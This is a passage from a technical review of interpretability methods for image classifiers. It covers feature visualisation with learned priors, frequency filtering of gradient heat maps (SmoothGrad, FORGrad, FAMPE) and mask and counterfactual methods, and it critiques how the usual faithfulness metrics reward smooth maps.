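$$x_{i-1}=x'_{i-1}+\zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}s(\hat x_0)$$

where $x'_{i-1}$ is the ordinary denoised image and $\zeta_i$ is a step size. This is an approximation. Exact sampling would require knowing how the tilt looks at every noise level, for which there is generally no usable formula. The program also switches the nudges off once the activation passes a preset cap. The proof that the method samples from $q_\beta$ covers only the ideal version.

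### Results on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 100 features that a sparse autoencoder variant found in DINOv3. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation. DiffExplainer, the third method in the table, optimises a text prompt for an image generator. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores of image quality.

| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
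| Activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM (higher is better) | 4.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Rating by GPT-5.4, from 1 to 4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Rating by Gemini, from 1 to 4 | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Seconds per image | 48 | 217 | 96 |
| GPU memory | 7.8 GB | 26.5 GB | 14.6 GB |

The human ratings also favour EnergyDPS, but there were only four raters, and one of them accounts for much of the difference. That rater gave MACO an average of 1.02 and EnergyDPS 3.57, while the other three averaged about 2.35 and 2.65. (The published individual ratings give overall means of 2.02 and 2.88, but the paper's main table lists 1.92 and 2.92.) An attractive picture of the wrong concept would still do well on the quality scores, so they can't show that EnergyDPS is more faithful.

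Sampling at several activation levels can reveal what a single maximum misses. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green court surfaces and line markings, while strongly activating samples showed a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the strongly activating samples would probably call the feature a ball detector.

### Visualising features inside diffusion models

Diffusion models can also be the network under study. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* visualises features that a sparse autoencoder found inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the latent into pixels. Optimising the latent directly is about ten times as fast as going through the decoder and avoids the checkerboards that the decoder's layers add to the gradient.

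The latent has failures of its own. Its values normally lie between −3 and 3, and when optimisation pushes them further, the decoder produces oversaturated, overexposed pictures. The paper adds two penalties on the latent $z$:

$$\mathrm{mean}\big(\max(|z|-3,\,0)^2\big)\quad\text{and}\quad|\mathrm{mean}(z)|+\big|\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z)}-1\big|$$

The left one keeps the values in range, and the right one keeps their mean near 0 and their standard deviation near 1. Neither restricts fine patterns. A latent that alternates between −1 and 1 from one position to the next satisfies both perfectly, so it makes sense that the method still needs spectral filtering of the gradient.

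Optimisation needed a good starting image, which the paper makes by amplifying the feature while the diffusion model generates a picture. When optimisation started from random noise, the image for every feature tested collapsed into high-frequency noise. Single channels gave poor pictures even with a starting image. One channel reached an activation of 14.3, far above its usual 3 to 5, but its picture showed only a mixture of eyes, paws and feathers.

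The sparse-autoencoder features were clearer. One consistently produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The training images that activated it had different subjects but shared this diagonal composition, which is hard to notice without the visualisation. The starting images had no consistent diagonal, so the optimisation must have added it. Another feature produced human figures at two of the three noise levels tested, but at the third it produced a plain image resembling the starting picture. The evidence is a small set of pictures that the researchers judged by eye.

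### What came from the model and what from the prior?

Learned priors give the most photorealistic images, but *Feature Visualization* raised the main objection to them in 2017: it may be unclear what in an image came from the model and what came from the prior. For example, if a neuron responds to wheels and the generator only produces wheels attached to cars, the image will show a car.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by using the same generator with three new networks. They trained each network on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. They cut the copied photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The images generated for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, respectively. Because the generator was the same,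 these differences must have come from the networks.

This is good evidence that a generator can convey unnatural preferences, but only those it can draw. For example, Nguyen and colleagues didn't train a network on classes marked by a faint checkerboard. If the generator couldn't reproduce the checkerboard, the visualisation would leave out the feature the network had learned.

Görgün and colleagues use the objection to argue for VITAL, which has no generative model. But VITAL's reference photographs are also a prior, and Görgün and colleagues showed how much that prior matters by mixing images from other classes into the 50 photographs while leaving the network unchanged.

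| Images from other classes | Own accuracy | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 59 | 67% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 73 | 61% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 87 | 56% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 113 | 47% |

The picture got steadily worse while the network's confidence in the class stayed almost perfect. High accuracy on the visualised network therefore can't show whether part of a picture came from the wrong photographs.

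Zhou and colleagues accept that explanations depend on the prior. When they replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while NRQM hardly changed. It would have been more useful to ask people whether the two sets of images suggested the same concept. In another experiment, they added a text prompt describing a great white shark. The activation stayed between about 16 and 18, but the images changed completely as the prompt's influence grew. Very different images can evidently produce the same activation, so whatever else guides the search can determine what the image shows.

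They reply that natural images are a sensible reference for a network trained on them, and that realism isn't the same as interpretability. They also concede that such a prior may hide unnatural evidence the model relies on. High-frequency patterns could be such evidence, if Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks use predictive features that people can't see.

One way to avoid the problem is to test an explanation on photographs that the prior did not help make. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) strengthen or weaken one sparse-autoencoder feature in a network's internal representation of a photograph, then use a learned decoder to turn the result back into an image. In one example, this turned a bird's tail feathers white. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then had to predict which of two unseen photographs would activate the feature more.

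It was right 73.0% of the time on a bird dataset with DINOv3 when given examples of strongly and weakly activating photographs, and 74.8% when also given the edited images. Adding the edited images raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, and lowered it by 0.7 in the eighth. The edited images therefore carry a little information about the network beyond what photographs provide. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited images back into the network, the activation of features of single image patches moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

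## Can filtering repair gradient heat maps?

A heat map starts from a real photograph, so it doesn't need a learned prior to look natural. Its grain comes from the gradient, and most repairs either average the gradient over altered copies of the photograph or remove the gradient's high spatial frequencies. Both make heat maps smoother, but it is harder to show that they make them more faithful, because the usual faithfulness scores also depend on smoothness.

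### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to every pixel, computes the input gradient, and averages over $N$ noisy copies:

$$M(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon_n),\qquad \varepsilon_n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The effect is easiest to follow for a single pixel, with the score written as a sum of waves in that pixel's brightness. The noise moves each copy to a different point on every wave. On a slow wave, all the copies have nearly the same slope and the average preserves it. On a fast wave, they land on rising and falling parts about equally often, so the slopes cancel. With Gaussian noise, the average slope of a wave of frequency $\omega$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. Differentiation has already multiplied the wave by $2\pi\omega$, so its total weight is

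$$2\pi\omega\,e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

This is small at very low and very high frequencies and largest at $\omega=1/(2\pi\sigma)$. In their paper on the spectral properties of explanations, Mehrpanah and colleagues describe noisy gradient methods in general as band-pass filters of this kind.

The earlier example had a main wave with one cycle between black and white and a faint ripple with 100 cycles, whose slope was five times as steep. Averaging over infinitely many noisy copies with $\sigma=0.01$, about two and a half grey levels, would reduce the ripple's slope to about a hundred-millionth of the main wave's. With 50 copies, the ripple still leaves a random slope about half as large as the main wave's steepest. Halving that takes four times as many copies, and each copy requires another backward pass.

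### Squared gradients and the choice of noise level

A popular variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, averages the squares of the gradients. For this version, Mehrpanah and colleagues derive

$$\mathbb E\big[(\nabla f)^2\big]\propto\int \omega^2\,S_f(\omega)\,e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\,d\omega$$

where $S_f(\omega)$ is the power of the wave with frequency $\omega$ in the model function. The factor $\omega^2$ comes from squaring the derivative. The exponential comes from the square root of the noise distribution, which is a Gaussian with variance $2\sigma^2$. Its Fourier transform falls as $e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, and squaring that doubles the exponent. To find the frequency with the most weight, set the derivative to zero:

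$$2\omega\,(1-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2)\,e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\omega=\frac{1}{2\sqrt2\,\pi\sigma}$$

Doubling the noise therefore halves the frequency that the heat map emphasises, which can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose the score varies with the brightness of pixel A as a wave that completes 1 cycle between black and white, and with the brightness of pixel B as a wave that completes 10 cycles. Both waves have a power of 1.

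| Noise level $\sigma$ | Weight of pixel A | Weight of pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 45 |
| 0.024 | 0.95 | about 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.0000003 |

Pixel B seems about 45 times as important as pixel A with little noise, but seems to have no importance with five times as much noise, even though the network and the photograph are the same.

However, the formula is not exact for the method it describes. The derivation blurs the gradient first and squares it afterwards, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared squares first and averages afterwards. For a single wave $\sin(2\pi\omega v)$ in the brightness $v$, the exact average is

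$$2\pi^2\omega^2\big(1+\cos(4\pi\omega v)\,e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\big)$$

The first term keeps its full value as the noise grows and only the second fades, so squaring preserves the advantage of fast waves. If both pixels sit at the steepest point of their wave, pixel B scores 50 to 100 times higher than pixel A at every noise level. The order can still reverse if pixel B starts near a crest, where its gradient is almost zero, but in that case noise raises pixel B's importance. The band-pass account and the reversal in the table hold for ordinary SmoothGrad, where the two pixels swap order at $\sigma=0.034$ instead of 0.024.

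Whatever the cause, the heat maps that Mehrpanah and colleagues publish for SmoothGrad-Squared change visibly with the noise level. They propose choosing the level by a fixed rule, the one at which the filter best matches the estimated spectrum of the classifier, or averaging over many levels. To test these ideas they used two common scores:

- Deletion removes pixels from the photograph in order of importance and tracks the probability of the class. A good heat map should make the probability fall quickly, so a low average is better.
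- Insertion starts from an uninformative image and adds the pixels in the same order. A high average is better.

On a vision transformer, ordinary SmoothGrad scored 0.230 for insertion, the squared version 0.375, and the squared version with the chosen noise level 0.412. Deletion improved from 0.213 to 0.209 and then 0.170. Squaring seems to greatly improve insertion, though the band-pass formula may not be the reason.

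SmoothGrad also has a more basic limitation: it smooths the gradient over changes in pixel brightness, not across positions in the image. For a linear detector with checkerboard weights, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so the average is the same checkerboard. The grid from a strided convolution can survive in the same way. The grain from max-pooling is easier to remove. In a flat part of the photograph, noise makes each of the four pixels in a block the largest a quarter of the time, so the average gradient is the same as with average-pooling.

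### The FORGrad procedure

FORGrad, the method that Muzellec and colleagues propose, filters across the image instead. It works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient for a photograph.
2. Take its Fourier transform, set every coefficient above a cut-off $c$ to zero, and transform back.
3. Use the filtered gradient wherever the explanation method would have used the original one.
4. Repeat this on 1,280 ImageNet photographs with cut-offs from 224 (no filtering) down to 0, and keep the one with the highest average of insertion minus deletion.
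5. Apply that cut-off to new photographs.

Step 4 is necessary only once for each combination of network and explanation method. The best cut-off differs between methods on the same network and between ResNets of different depths. In one published example, for a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, the best cut-off is 10. Muzellec and colleagues give the unit as cycles per image, but an image 224 pixels wide holds at most 112 cycles, so the number may be the width of the block of coefficients that they keep. Either way, a cut-off of 10 removes every wave shorter than about 22 pixels. That removes much more than the checkerboard from a single pooling layer, including most of the detail along the edges of objects.

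Filtering the gradient usually worked better than filtering the finished heat map. For SmoothGrad, insertion minus deletion was 0.37 when the gradient was filtered and 0.32 when the heat map was filtered. This is probably because many heat maps discard the gradient's sign. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, its absolute value is 1 everywhere. A low-pass filter removes the alternating pattern completely but leaves the flat one unchanged, so discarding the sign before filtering can turn artifacts into apparent importance that no later filter can remove. For the simplest heat map, called Saliency below, the order made no difference to the score.

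The table gives the results for ResNet50 on a different set of 1,280 photographs. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU. RISE uses no gradients and instead hides random parts of the photograph thousands of times, then averages the masks, weighting each mask by the resulting score.

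| Method | Insertion minus deletion, unfiltered | Filtered | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 41 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.33 | – | 5 |
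| RISE | 0.41 | – | 626 |

Filtering improved the weaker gradient methods considerably and added almost no computing time. RISE still scored highest, but it took 13 times as long as filtered SmoothGrad. The best score among the gradient methods rose only from 0.36 to 0.37, because the two strongest, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, gained nothing. There is little reason to add the filter to either of them. Among the quick methods, Grad-CAM++ scored higher than filtered Saliency, though its maps are coarse.

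The effect was smaller on a vision transformer. Saliency rose from 0.09 to 0.10 and SmoothGrad from 0.11 to 0.17, while VarGrad fell from 0.16 to 0.15. Integrated Gradients rose from 0.19 to 0.21, the highest score of any method on that network. ConvNeXt gave mixed results. Saliency rose from −0.01 to 0.06, but Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07, and no filtered method reached 0.11. Muzellec and colleagues say filtering improves this score or at least doesn't reduce it. That can be guaranteed only on the photographs used to choose the cut-off, because the options there include leaving the map unfiltered.

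They also ran a standard sanity check, which replaces the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer to see how much the heat map changes. A map that barely changes can't be explaining what the network learned. Adding the low-pass filter didn't change which methods passed, so filtering doesn't make a heat map insensitive to the weights, but it can't repair one that already is.

### Do the scores favour smooth maps?

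FORGrad chooses its cut-off by maximising insertion minus deletion, then reports the same score as its main result. Using different photographs for the two steps rules out overfitting to particular images, but the cut-off could still be overfitted to the score. If smoother heat maps score higher whether or not they are more accurate, they will do so on any photographs.

A third score, μFidelity, depends less on the choice of cut-off. It replaces random sets of pixels with a baseline value and correlates the drop in the class score with the total importance of those pixels. Filtering hardly changed it on ResNet50, where Saliency went from 0.40 to 0.39 and SmoothGrad from 0.45 to 0.44. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias of μFidelity towards high frequencies. They tested for this bias with two kinds of heat map that contain no information, one with a smooth blob at a random position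 and the other with the blob's pixels scattered over the image.

| Heat map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Same pixels, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

The scattered map gets most of Saliency's μFidelity without containing any information, so that score is weak evidence for either side. The scattered map also scores 0.059 higher than the blob on insertion minus deletion, a metric in which Muzellec and colleagues see no bias. Nearly all the difference comes from deletion. This could be because scattered holes cover the whole photograph with fine speckle, which may confuse the network without hiding the object. If anything, such a bias would work against FORGrad.

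But random maps can't show whether smoothness helps a map that already highlights the right object. One per cent of a 224 × 224 image is about 500 pixels, which would fill a disc 25 pixels across. Such a disc might show a whole eye, while the same number of pixels scattered over the animal's head would be isolated dots. Insertion should therefore score the compact map higher, even if both maps highlight the same head.

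Mehrpanah and colleagues checked their own results with an experiment that also bears directly on this question. They scored the same ResNet-50 heat maps several times, adding square patches around the important pixels instead of single pixels, and measured the score against the area that actually changed.

| Heat map | Insertion, single pixels | 3 by 3 patches | 5 by 5 patches | 7 by 7 patches |
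|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.212 | 0.350 | 0.384 | 0.408 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.208 | 0.285 | 0.322 | 0.357 |
| RISE | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.496 |

SmoothGrad's score nearly doubled although its heat maps had not changed. RISE, whose maps are already smooth, gained nothing. About two thirds of RISE's lead over SmoothGrad in the first column disappears by the last, so much of that lead came from the graininess of SmoothGrad's maps rather than the regions they highlighted. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that patches also act as a low-pass filter, applied during evaluation instead of explanation. FORGrad may gain in the same way, by smoothing the map to suit the metric. Scoring its filtered and unfiltered maps with patches would show how much of the improvement remains.

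FORGrad's results also suggest that insertion accounts for most of the gain. In one control, Muzellec and colleagues filled the missing pixels with random noise instead of zeros. Filtering then improved insertion for six of the seven gradient methods but made deletion worse for five. SmoothGrad's total rose only from 0.18 to 0.21, compared with a rise from 0.23 to 0.37 in the main experiment, and Grad-CAM scored 0.30 without filtering. A statistical analysis of their main results gave strong evidence that filtering changes insertion (a Bayes factor of 11.3) but very little evidence that it changes deletion (1.8).

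The comparison with RISE has its own bias, because the paper that introduced RISE also introduced the insertion and deletion tests. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that methods like RISE may score well partly because they hide and reveal pixels much as the tests do. The scores could therefore underrate a gradient method that nearly matches RISE, or the method could have acquired the same property that raises scores on these tests.

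### Replacing the layers that cause the grid

A low-pass filter removes everything above its cut-off, whether it came from the architecture or the photograph. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt et al.) targets only the grid pattern from strided convolutions and tests three methods on ResNets.

The simplest filtering method changes only the backward pass. At each strided layer, it makes four copies of the gradient, shifts them by 0 or 1 pixel along each axis, and averages them. Like random shifts in feature visualisation, this cancels the grid pattern, but it does so exactly and in a single backward pass. However, the resulting map is no longer the gradient of the network that made the prediction.

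The second method averages over the same four shifts in the forward pass, so the gradient is correct for the altered network. But this change reduced a ResNet34's ImageNet accuracy from 73.3% to 53.3%.

The third method, the bilinear surrogate, replaces each strided convolution with a stride-1 convolution, a bilinear downsampling step and another stride-1 convolution. Herdt and colleagues trained each replacement to reproduce the original layer's output and kept the rest of the network fixed. This requires training data, but accuracy barely changed, falling from 73.3% to 73.1% for the ResNet34 and from 76.2% to 76.1% for a ResNet50.

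Total variation measures the grain that remains after the maps are rescaled to a common size. The maps in the table use DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image. All changes are relative to the original network. The grain figures are averaged over all four models tested, and the other two columns over the ImageNet models.

| Method | Total variation | Insertion score | Deletion score |
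|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear surrogate | −10.5% | +2.1% | +11.8% (worse) |
| Averaging in the backward pass | −13.9% | +0.8% | +16.2% (worse) |
| Averaging in the forward pass | −17.2% | −7.0% | +44.2% (worse) |

With the first two methods, insertion improves slightly and deletion gets worse, as with FORGrad with noise-filled pixels. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided layers make the original network depend more on some pixels than on others, while the surrogate uses pixels more evenly. Deleting the few pixels that matter most would then hurt the original network more than the surrogate. If so, part of the grid correctly describes the original network, and the surrogate's smoother maps describe a slightly different network.

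The method applies to heat maps for hidden layers, not for the input. It leaves the network's first strided convolution unchanged, so it could not remove the grid that this layer adds when the gradient is propagated back to the pixels. Instead, one has to enlarge the hidden-layer map and assume that each position still corresponds to the same place in the image. This was good enough to be useful on microscope images of tissue. For a tumour detector, maps from an early layer of the surrogate highlighted individual cell nuclei, while the input map showed mostly edges and noise, and the map from the last layer covered the whole tumour.

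### Choosing a frequency band for each network

Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, criticise FORGrad for using one cut-off for all photographs and for being able only to suppress high frequencies. Their method, FAMPE, changes the frequencies of the photograph instead of those of the gradient. It splits the photograph's spectrum at the radius that contains 90% of its energy and makes 20 altered copies:

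$$x_i=\mathcal F^{-1}\Big(\mathcal F(x+\text{noise})\odot\big(\alpha\,L\odot n_i+(1-\alpha)\,H\odot n'_i\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ and $H$ are masks for the low and high frequencies, and $n_i$ and $n'_i$ are random multipliers that average 1. Setting $\alpha=1$ keeps only the coarse shapes, and $\alpha=0$ keeps only the fine detail. The program averages the gradient $g$ of the classification loss over the copies, moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction of $\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and repeats this ten times. It then multiplies each step by its gradient and adds up the results to get the heat map. Since $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g=\eta|g|$, FAMPE is essentially SmoothGrad with noise shaped by frequency, summed along the path of an adversarial attack.

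The best $\alpha$ was 0.1 for MaxViT-T, 0.4 for Inception-v3, 0.7 for a ResNet-50, and 0.8 for VGG-16 and a standard vision transformer. Compared with AttEXplore, a similar method that treats all frequencies alike, these settings raised the insertion score by 15.4% on MaxViT-T and by 3.7% to 5.5% on three other networks, but did not improve it on Inception-v3.

Yavari and colleagues correctly argue that a low-pass filter can't represent the preference of MaxViT-T and Inception-v3 for high frequencies. But this preference concerns which altered photographs give the most useful gradients, and a low-pass filter could still improve those gradients afterwards. They don't compare their method directly with FORGrad, so they don't show that a fixed cut-off is worse.

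FAMPE's evaluation is also circular, because each network uses the $\alpha$ that gave it the highest insertion score on the same 1,000 photographs that produced the main results. This probably inflates the gains only a little, since there were only 11 settings and neighbouring settings also beat AttEXplore. A more elaborate version chooses $\alpha$ separately for each photograph, using an approximate insertion test that takes little compute. It raised the average insertion score across the five networks from 0.425 to 0.460.

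Yavari and colleagues checked this gain with a test that doesn't depend on the network's output, measuring how often the brightest point of the map fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object and how much of the map's total weight did. Choosing $\alpha$ for each photograph improved only three of the ten results and worsened one, although insertion scores had improved on every network. On Inception-v3, the maps located objects less well than AttEXplore's on both measures. Yavari and colleagues conclude that any method tuned on insertion needs an independent check, and FORGrad has not had one of this kind.

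### SmoothGrad across eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including a ResNet-50 and several recent kinds of transformer. The benchmark compares SmoothGrad with the plain gradient on scores that neither method was tuned for, but it doesn't include FORGrad or use insertion and deletion.

In the table, "weight on object" is the share of the heat map's total weight that falls within the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18. The Faithfulness Estimate hides 448 input values at a time and compares their importance in the heat map with the resulting change in the network's output. Higher is better for both.

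| Network | Weight on object, plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Faithfulness Estimate, plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.050 | −0.034 |
| Swin-B | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.159 | 0.030 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.228 | −0.269 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.307 | −0.328 |
| MobileViT | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.044 | −0.037 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
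| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.156 | 0.085 |

SmoothGrad put more weight on the object for six of the eight networks, but its Faithfulness Estimate was lower for six. The two scores conflict most for PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. A network can use the background, so a map that fits the object better may describe the network less well. Nishankar and colleagues treat the Faithfulness Estimate as inconclusive because the differences between methods narrowly miss statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A correlation score similar to μFidelity did not separate the methods.

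The benchmark also raises doubts about FORGrad's stability results. Muzellec and colleagues measured stability as the distance between the heat maps of a photograph and a slightly noisy copy. Filtering reduced this distance from 0.67 to 0.53 for Saliency. For VarGrad, the distance was only 0.003 on ResNet-50 and about 10⁻¹⁰ on ConvNeXt. Values that small suggest that Muzellec and colleagues did not rescale the maps first. If so, filtering would shrink the distance just by removing energy from both maps. Nishankar and colleagues did rescale their maps and found VarGrad less stable than SmoothGrad on every network, with a score of 0.61 against 0.24 on ResNet-50.

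Rankings of the methods also transferred poorly between networks. Across pairs of networks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. These rankings use the position of the brightest point, which is an easy test to pass because the boxes cover 59% of the average image. The networks differ in size as well as design. Still, a filter that works well on ResNet-50 needs to be tested again on any other network, even after its cut-off is re-tuned there, as the drop for Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt illustrates.

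## How are masks and counterfactual images kept from becoming adversarial examples?

Learned masks and counterfactuals alter the photograph itself, whereas filtering a heat map changes only how the explanation looks. The optimiser chooses the alteration by its effect on the network. Counterfactuals are at greater risk of becoming adversarial examples because the two are defined in nearly the same way. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, call counterfactual explanations of classifiers "simply adversarial perturbations, by a different name".

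Static in a synthesised image is visible, but a counterfactual can look convincing even when the visible edit causes only part of the change in the classifier's score. Suppose a linear classifier's score must fall by 10 for the label to flip, and darkening the hair in a portrait lowers it by 4. In the earlier linear example, an invisible pattern of one grey level per pixel moved the score by 590, so a much fainter one could easily lower it by the remaining 6. A viewer would then wrongly conclude that hair colour alone determines the label.

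### Masks that cannot draw

A mask can change an image in fewer ways than a counterfactual can, because it can only move each pixel towards the fill that replaces deleted areas. But an unrestricted mask for an image of 224 by 224 pixels still has 50,176 separate values. If the fill is a constant colour, such a mask can create almost any pattern in a clear sky. This happened in Fong and Vedaldi's example, where the mask added sharp shapes to the sky but did not delete the pole. A blurred copy of the photograph is a safer fill, because a blurred sky still looks like sky, so the mask cannot create patterns by blending the two.

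Their full objective adds two safeguards to the bare formula:

$$\min_m\;\lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb E_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau);m))\big]$$

- The first term charges for deleted area, with a weight of 0.0001.
- The second is a total-variation penalty on the mask, with a weight of 0.01 and an exponent of 3, which favours gradual changes over sharp jumps even more than squared differences do.
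- The third is the class score, averaged over random shifts of up to 3 pixels between photograph and mask.

The way the mask $m$ is built also limits its detail. The program optimises a grid of only 28 by 28 values, enlarges it by a factor of eight and blurs the result with a width of 5 pixels. The shortest wavelength the grid can represent is 16 pixels after enlargement, and the blur reduces a wave of that length to about 15% of its amplitude. The mask can therefore fade parts of the photograph in and out, but it cannot add fine patterns of its own.

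Fong and Vedaldi's listed settings for the sky example include the total-variation penalty, with the same weight and exponent as in the final recipe, although they present the failed masks as a problem with the bare formula. If the list is accurate, the penalty alone did not prevent the sharp shapes, and the coarse grid, the shifts and the blurred fill probably account for much of the improvement.

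To check that the masks had found the right regions, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, turned them into hard-edged masks and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. GoogLeNet's score fell quickly whether the masked region was filled with a constant colour, noise or a blur. A mask tuned to trigger one particular artifact would probably stop working after all those changes. The mask for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon instead of the jar, and hiding each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the score. But the method often missed very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the penalties on area and roughness.

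A 2019 follow-up by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi replaced the penalty weights with a family of masks that cover a chosen share of the image, such as 20%. This leaves fewer settings to tune, but the masks are extremely smooth.

### Masks on wavelets and shearlets

A smooth pixel mask can't keep a harp and delete the child playing it, because the strings and the child overlap. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by masking coefficients that represent the image's structure at different scales and directions, instead of its pixels.

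Their starting point was CartoonX, an earlier method that masks wavelet coefficients. A wavelet is a short ripple with a position, a size and a direction. A Fourier wave crosses the whole image, whereas a wavelet covers only a small area, so a mask can remove fine detail in one place and keep it in another. CartoonX looks for a few wavelets that preserve the prediction, and the result resembles a cartoon with smooth areas and a few outlines. ShearletX, the newer method, uses shearlets, which are elongated and come in many more directions, so a few of them can describe a long edge. With $\mathcal S$ as the shearlet transform, it solves

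$$\max_m\;\mathbb E_u\big[P_c(\mathcal S^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal S(x)+(1-m)\odot u))\big]-\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1-\lambda_2\lVert\mathcal S^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal S(x))\rVert_1$$

The objective has three terms, none of which rewards smoothness. The first is the class probability after random noise $u$ replaces the deleted coefficients. The second keeps the number of shearlets small. The third penalises any brightness remaining in the explanation, which removes the blurry areas that CartoonX leaves behind.

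Kolek and colleagues prove that such a mask cannot create new edges in a continuous image. As the shearlets get smaller, their coefficients shrink much more slowly at edges than elsewhere. Multiplying the coefficients by bounded mask values can make them shrink faster but never more slowly, so no new edge can appear.

The theorem describes infinitely fine scales, but a digital image has only a few. For example, suppose an eight-pixel ramp with values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 is split into block-shaped wavelets, the simplest kind. Keeping only the average and the widest wavelet gives 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5. The original ramp rises by 1 at every pixel, but the masked version jumps by 4 in the middle. The smoother wavelets that the theorem requires would spread this jump over several pixels, but a viewer might still see a contour.

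Kolek and colleagues measured these artifacts with a hallucination score, which is the number of edge pixels that appear only in the explanation divided by the number of edge pixels in the original image. On 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18, unrestricted pixel masks had extremely high scores, and one of them showed a barn that wasn't in the photograph. Smooth pixel masks scored almost zero. ShearletX scored somewhat higher on average, but far below the unrestricted masks.

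The other score divides the share of the class probability that remains after masking by the share of image information that remains. ShearletX beat the smooth masks on all three versions of this score, but the unrestricted masks scored highest on the version that measures information by entropy. An adversarial mask scores very well because it produces a high class probability while keeping very little of the image, so this score is informative only alongside the hallucination score. ShearletX is about five times slower than smooth pixel masks.

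A mask that creates no new edges can still mislead by weakening some textures and keeping others until the class probability rises, or by distorting colours. But it cannot add much detail to a flat sky, because the coefficients there are already close to zero.

### Running the attack through a diffusion model

Counterfactual images have to add things, so masks are not enough for them. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, accept that the search is an adversarial attack and put a filter between the image and the classifier. Their method is called ACE:

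1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the current image $x'$ and remove it again with a diffusion model trained on similar images. Call the result $F(x')$.
2. Classify $F(x')$ and compute the gradient of $L(F(x');y')+\lambda\,d(x',x)$ with respect to $x'$. Here $L$ is the classification loss for the target class $y'$, and $d$ is the distance from the original $x$.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of the gradient, and repeat for 50 steps. Jeanneret and colleagues call the result the pre-explanation.
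4. Mark the regions where the pre-explanation differs most from the original.
5. Denoise the pre-explanation once more, pasting in the original (with matching noise) outside the marked regions at every step.

The added noise masks a faint checkerboard, and the diffusion model is unlikely to restore it. As with an image generator, the gradient passes back through the diffusion model, so patterns that the model removes contribute little to the gradient. The classifier's weights do not change.

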